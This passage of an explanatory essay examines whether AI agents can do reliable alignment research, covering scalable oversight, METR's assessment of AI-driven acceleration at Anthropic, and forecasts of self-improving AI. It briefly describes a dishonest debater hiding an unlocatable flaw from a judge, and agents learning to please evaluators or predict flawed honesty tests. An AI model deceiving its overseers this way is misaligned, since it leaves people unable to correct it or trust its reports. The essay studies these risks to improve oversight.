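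Readers can also give agents' work less weight. One reader of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues expected people to realize that much of this research was unreliable but not to know which parts. People might then learn no more from millions of papers by agents than from thousands by people, and the main harm would be slow progress rather than false confidence. This seems likely for cautious readers who have time to wait. But how much less weight to give the work depends on how strongly its errors are correlated, and a company that wants to release its next model has an incentive to assume that the correlation is low.

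### Hoping that judgment carries over from easier tasks

If people cannot reliably judge the work, training agents to win their approval will not make it reliable. One alternative is to train agents on related tasks that people can judge, and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would also become good at designing new ones.

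The training experiments described earlier found that skill at checkable tasks carries over only partly. In this case, developers also could not tell how much had carried over, because they would need to know which of the agent's new tests detected dishonesty. If the existing tests measured something other than dishonesty, the agent would have learned to predict that instead. Models' success at writing is weak evidence that skill carries over, since people can judge writing well enough to train a model on it directly.

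Irving's distrust of this approach comes partly from experience. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. When the researchers also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The interviewer suggested that a more capable model would avoid this mistake. Irving agreed that better models may generalize better, but he doesn't think anyone should count on this as much as AI companies do.

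To rely on this remedy, researchers would need either a theory that predicts when a skill will carry over to the hard task or a separate way to check that task. Carlsmith's series of increasingly difficult problems is a reasonable start on such a theory, but something important may change just beyond the hardest problem people can grade.

### Splitting a judgment into parts

The other remedy is to divide a judgment that people make badly into smaller ones that they make well. In debate, a method that Irving helped to invent, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The person has to evaluate only the step on which the two systems disagree, not the whole argument. Debate and similar methods are known as scalable oversight.

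Dividing a problem into parts only works if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. A safety assessment might depend on how relevant an experiment with a small model is to a much larger one, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the assessment itself. Dividing the problem may still help, but nobody knows how much.

The answers also have to be combined. In a mathematical proof, the conclusion is true if every step is correct, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities, and a mistaken assumption can affect many of them. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods cannot satisfactorily combine such answers, so the problem of correlated studies remains.

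Another weakness appeared when Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. The researchers found and fixed several ways to cheat, but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could present a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one would ask where. Irving says nobody has a good solution, and that other forms of scalable oversight could fail in the same way. Current models can't provide a realistic test of long debates, because their arguments break down after a few exchanges.

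Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing both remedies on problems that only experts can judge, much as Carlsmith does with string theory. Supporters and critics of automation therefore agree a good deal about which experiments to run next. They disagree more over how much a good result would prove about systems that no expert can judge.

Irving and Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper, have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to automate much of its own alignment research. Its founders describe automated alignment as "possible, if not necessarily in time". They want agents to work on mathematical theory as well as experiments, so that a false result has to pass two different kinds of check. A program can check a proof, but the founders expect their theories to describe only simplified versions of real systems. Someone also has to choose the definitions, and the founders suggest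 that this may be the hardest part of mathematics.

### Fields where mistakes are harmless

Only part of this argument applies widely outside alignment. Agents may produce mistakes that reviewers miss in any field where people judge the work badly, but only in a few fields could one such mistake do irreversible harm. If an agent proposes a bad way to train a more capable model, the training fails and the company tries something else. Agents could be useful in such work even if nine out of ten of their ideas failed, provided each failure was cheap and easy to see.

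Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies have strong commercial reasons to improve methods of evaluation, since they will want agents that do good research in biology and other sciences. Alignment researchers could then use those methods. He worries that the improvements might come too late, because companies may automate AI research first and leave the other sciences until their systems are already dangerously capable.

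However, if a mistake is harmless, nobody may ever have to correct it. Suppose agents wrote a hundred papers concluding that language models have beliefs, all using the same mistaken definition of belief. No training run would fail and no patient would die as a result, so the mistake might last for decades. A philosopher who read the papers for their arguments would lose little, but someone who treated them as a hundred separate pieces of evidence would be badly misled.

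A mistaken result can also become harmful when someone uses it. A mistaken theory of belief does little damage in a philosophy journal, but it could do a lot if a developer relied on it to decide whether a powerful model was lying.

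## What is seen inside AI laboratories, and what forecasts assume

Agents already do research on a large scale inside AI companies, mostly on building better AI. Jaffe and Sherburn cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that agents are automating a large amount of this research. When METR assessed four leading companies in early 2026, it found no evidence that any relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. METR has since spent eleven weeks inside one of those companies.

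### What METR found at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, from August to October 2026, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

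The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

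METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, this means that AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

According to METR, AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life". If this is right, Anthropic doubled its pace while people still took part in the most important work.

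Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

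METR also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. But the findings seem to have surprised the team. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR had not anticipated substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

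### Checks before a release

METR also assesses individual Anthropic models before release, and relies heavily on what the company tells it. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and ten business days to run its own tests. These tests included Sunlight, an open-ended research task that ends in a written report, and a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

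In June, after seeing Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success on an open-ended task, METR judged that the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR was uncertain about the next model, Mythos 5.2, but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research and development. METR did find Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor on verifiable tasks, based mainly on the speedrun and on information from Anthropic. The speedrun tests a good deal of experimental skill, but it is scored by time.

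### What Anthropic says about its models

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Another figure covers work that is closer to open-ended. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time on the hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This is a large improvement at working out what a vague request means. Still, a vague coding task ends in a program that somebody can run, and the person who set the task usually knows when the program does what they wanted. Tom's Hardware also notes that nobody had audited Anthropic's figures, which appeared days after the company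 filed to go public.

Anthropic has been more critical of its models' judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. It was good at reviewing literature and doing computational analysis, but poor at telling which technical details mattered.

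The same exercise gives reason for caution about relying on users' impressions. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. They may well have been right, but no report in the exercise has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

### What insiders can and cannot know

Lab employees can see unreleased models. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Data on unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. Employees also know which of their ideas worked, and can compare a project with similar ones they did before agents existed.

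They are much less reliable at estimating how far AI has sped them up. In February, Anthropic used a survey of its staff to argue that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

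What a productivity figure means can matter as much as whether it is accurate. Anthropic reported earlier in the year that its employees were four times as productive with Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading, in which the company benefits as much from all its AI as it would from having no AI but technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers a gain of that size very unlikely. An employee who had only written four times as much code could honestly have given the same answer.

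Experiments avoid some of these problems, but the choice of tasks can bias their results. To measure how AI affects programming speed, METR had developers submit tasks and do some of them without AI. METR (2026) found that 30 to 50 percent of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the measured speedup was probably too low.

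Companies also decide how to present their estimates, and Anthropic has a reason to care whether its own reaches 2. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and thought it more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

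METR accepts in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the dispute is mostly about what a company should do when it is close to a limit it set itself.

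None of these figures directly measures research taste. A researcher could work ten times faster because agents write all the code, while still choosing every research question. Evidence about agents' judgment has to come from records of who made which decisions and how they turned out, and a company is unlikely to publish records that would help its competitors.

### The part that stays slow

Forecasters need to know how much difference it makes if agents speed up most of the work but not all of it. Suppose a share s of the work cannot be sped up, and the rest runs k times faster. The whole then runs

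1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

times faster. For example, in a project that used to take 100 days, people spend 20 days choosing questions and interpreting results, and the other 80 days go to work that agents can do ten times faster. The project now takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if the agents' work took no time at all, the project would take 20 days, so it could never run more than five times faster.

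| Share that cannot be sped up (s) | Rest 3 times faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Reducing s, the share of the work that agents do not speed up, helps more than making the agents faster once they already do the rest quickly. When s is 20 percent and the rest is ten times faster, halving s raises the overall speedup from 3.6 to 5.3, while doubling the agents' speed raises it only to 4.2.

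The formula can also be used to check insiders' claims. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff have said informally that internal models now speed them up about twelvefold. If that figure covers their whole job, at most a twelfth of the work, or about 8 percent, can still be going at its old speed. That would leave very little time for meetings or for thinking without a model's help.

Using standard economic assumptions, Kwa (2026) of METR inferred from the eightfold increase in code that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. If coding has become eight times faster and nothing else has changed, researchers must have spent at least 57 percent of their time coding before the speedup for the formula to give a doubling.

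Several things could make s smaller. Agents might learn to do some of the judging, or quick experiments might settle decisions that people used to deliberate over for a week, much as the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study dropped bad ideas after quick tests. A company could also reduce s by changing what it researches, favoring projects that need little judgment, such as raising a score. Questions that are hard to score might then get less attention.

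Other changes would make s matter less without reducing it. If programmers no longer have to program, some of them can judge research instead, and the company can run more projects at once. No single project would finish sooner, and people with good judgment may be scarce. But s can also grow, because somebody has to review what agents produce. If reviewing added 10 days to the 28-day project, the speedup would fall from 3.6 to 2.6.

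Cotra reaches much higher figures by a different calculation. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If better methods used to supply a share f of progress, and only that share has sped up, by a factor x, then overall progress is (1 − f) + fx times as fast as before. Overall progress is twice as fast when x is 1 + 1/f, which is 3 if f is a half and 2.5 if f is two thirds. Cotra also estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

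Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, with the rate of discovery proportional to √(LC), where L is labor and C is computing power. If C stays the same, discovering methods two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster discovery also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers must now be working about ten times faster, close to the twelvefold speedup that staff report.

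The square-root formula sets no limit on progress, so a hundred times as much labor would always give ten times the discoveries, even without more processors. Under the bottleneck formula, a laboratory that spends half its time waiting for experiments can never more than double its pace. The square-root formula overestimates progress at the extremes, because no amount of thought replaces the result of an experiment that nobody has run. But the bottleneck formula's limit is too low, because researchers who can think faster can also design smaller experiments and skip pointless ones. A forecast can therefore depend as much on the choice of formula as on anything METR measured.

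Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have little basis for estimating s.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, by the same forecasters as the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates when AI will become superintelligent. It treats research taste as a multiplier on experiments, so an agent with twice the taste learns as much from one experiment as another agent does from two. In the model, better taste leads to better AI systems, which have better taste themselves, while further improvements become harder to find.

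A taste-only singularity occurs if better taste raises research productivity faster than the research needed for each further improvement grows, without help from other sources of acceleration. Suppose the first round of improvement takes 12 months and each round requires twice as much research as the last. If each new generation of models makes research 2.5 times as productive, the next rounds take 9.6 months, then 7.7, then 6.1. Infinitely many rounds would fit into five years, so the calculation must stop applying before then. If each generation made research only 1.8 times as productive, the next rounds would take longer, at 13.3 months and then 14.8. Small differences in how fast taste improves can therefore determine whether progress accelerates or slows down.

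When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's recent trend into the model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe the substitution as naive, and it assumes that TasteVal reflects taste in frontier research and that the trend will continue.

If the best model's multiplier of 2.3 kept doubling every 3.0 months, it would reach about 37 after another year, and a model would need roughly an hour of computing to match what an expert did in 40 hours. But the confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months, so the multiplier after a year could be anywhere from about 12 to 300. Final scores would improve by a factor of only about 1.8 in a year if their own trend continued. A forecaster who thinks the quality of the best result matters more than how soon a model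 reaches it should therefore expect much slower progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn's multiplier measures time saved on a single processor running one experiment at a time. They warn that saved time is not interchangeable with more processors, because a longer run gives more chances to learn from results. However, models might do even better if as much money were spent on each run as an expert costs.

Other forecasts that start from Anthropic's data give earlier dates. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the company's data on its use of AI in research and projected that Claude would lead that research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation in which acceleration compounds implies superintelligence within a year. Both extrapolations assume that agents will take over the remaining human decisions about as smoothly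 as they took over coding.

### The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, dispute that assumption. Many forecasts of explosive progress rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. Most tests of how close this is use tasks whose success is easy to verify. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has improved rapidly on such tasks and expect this to continue. But they see "a growing chasm" between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones, and cite the shadow evaluations, in which experts rejected both agents' papers.

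Those evaluations are good evidence of a gap but weaker evidence that it is growing, because showing growth would take at least two measurements and Kapoor and colleagues have so far published one round. They take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want early warning of it.

TasteVal is a rough second check. Claude Opus 5.0 had about nine times the multiplier of the older Opus 4.5 when the scoring method was hidden, compared with eight times when the score was visible. Hiding the score roughly halved both multipliers, so it did not hurt the newer model proportionally more. If this pattern held generally, which four tasks are far too few to establish, it would delay the trend by only one doubling, or about three months.

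AI could also improve very fast without agents that do open-ended research. Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace while people still chose most of the directions. Much of the work in improving a model is crisp, or close to it. Agents that were excellent at such work could produce several more years' worth of progress in one year, if people already had enough good ideas for them to carry out. If people's decisions take up a fifth of the work, the bottleneck formula limits the speedup to a factor of five, which would still be dramatic.

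How long the speedup could last depends on whether important improvements keep coming from existing research directions. If progress required a new idea of what to train models for, or a new way to measure what they can do, faster work on the existing directions would bring smaller and smaller gains. METR's measurements could be slow to reveal this because they are largely scores on well-specified tasks. A company could keep raising those scores for some time after its models stopped improving at anything else.

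Kapoor and colleagues also expect human and organizational change to limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities do. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They then ask whether more efficient ways of testing drugs could shorten the trials.
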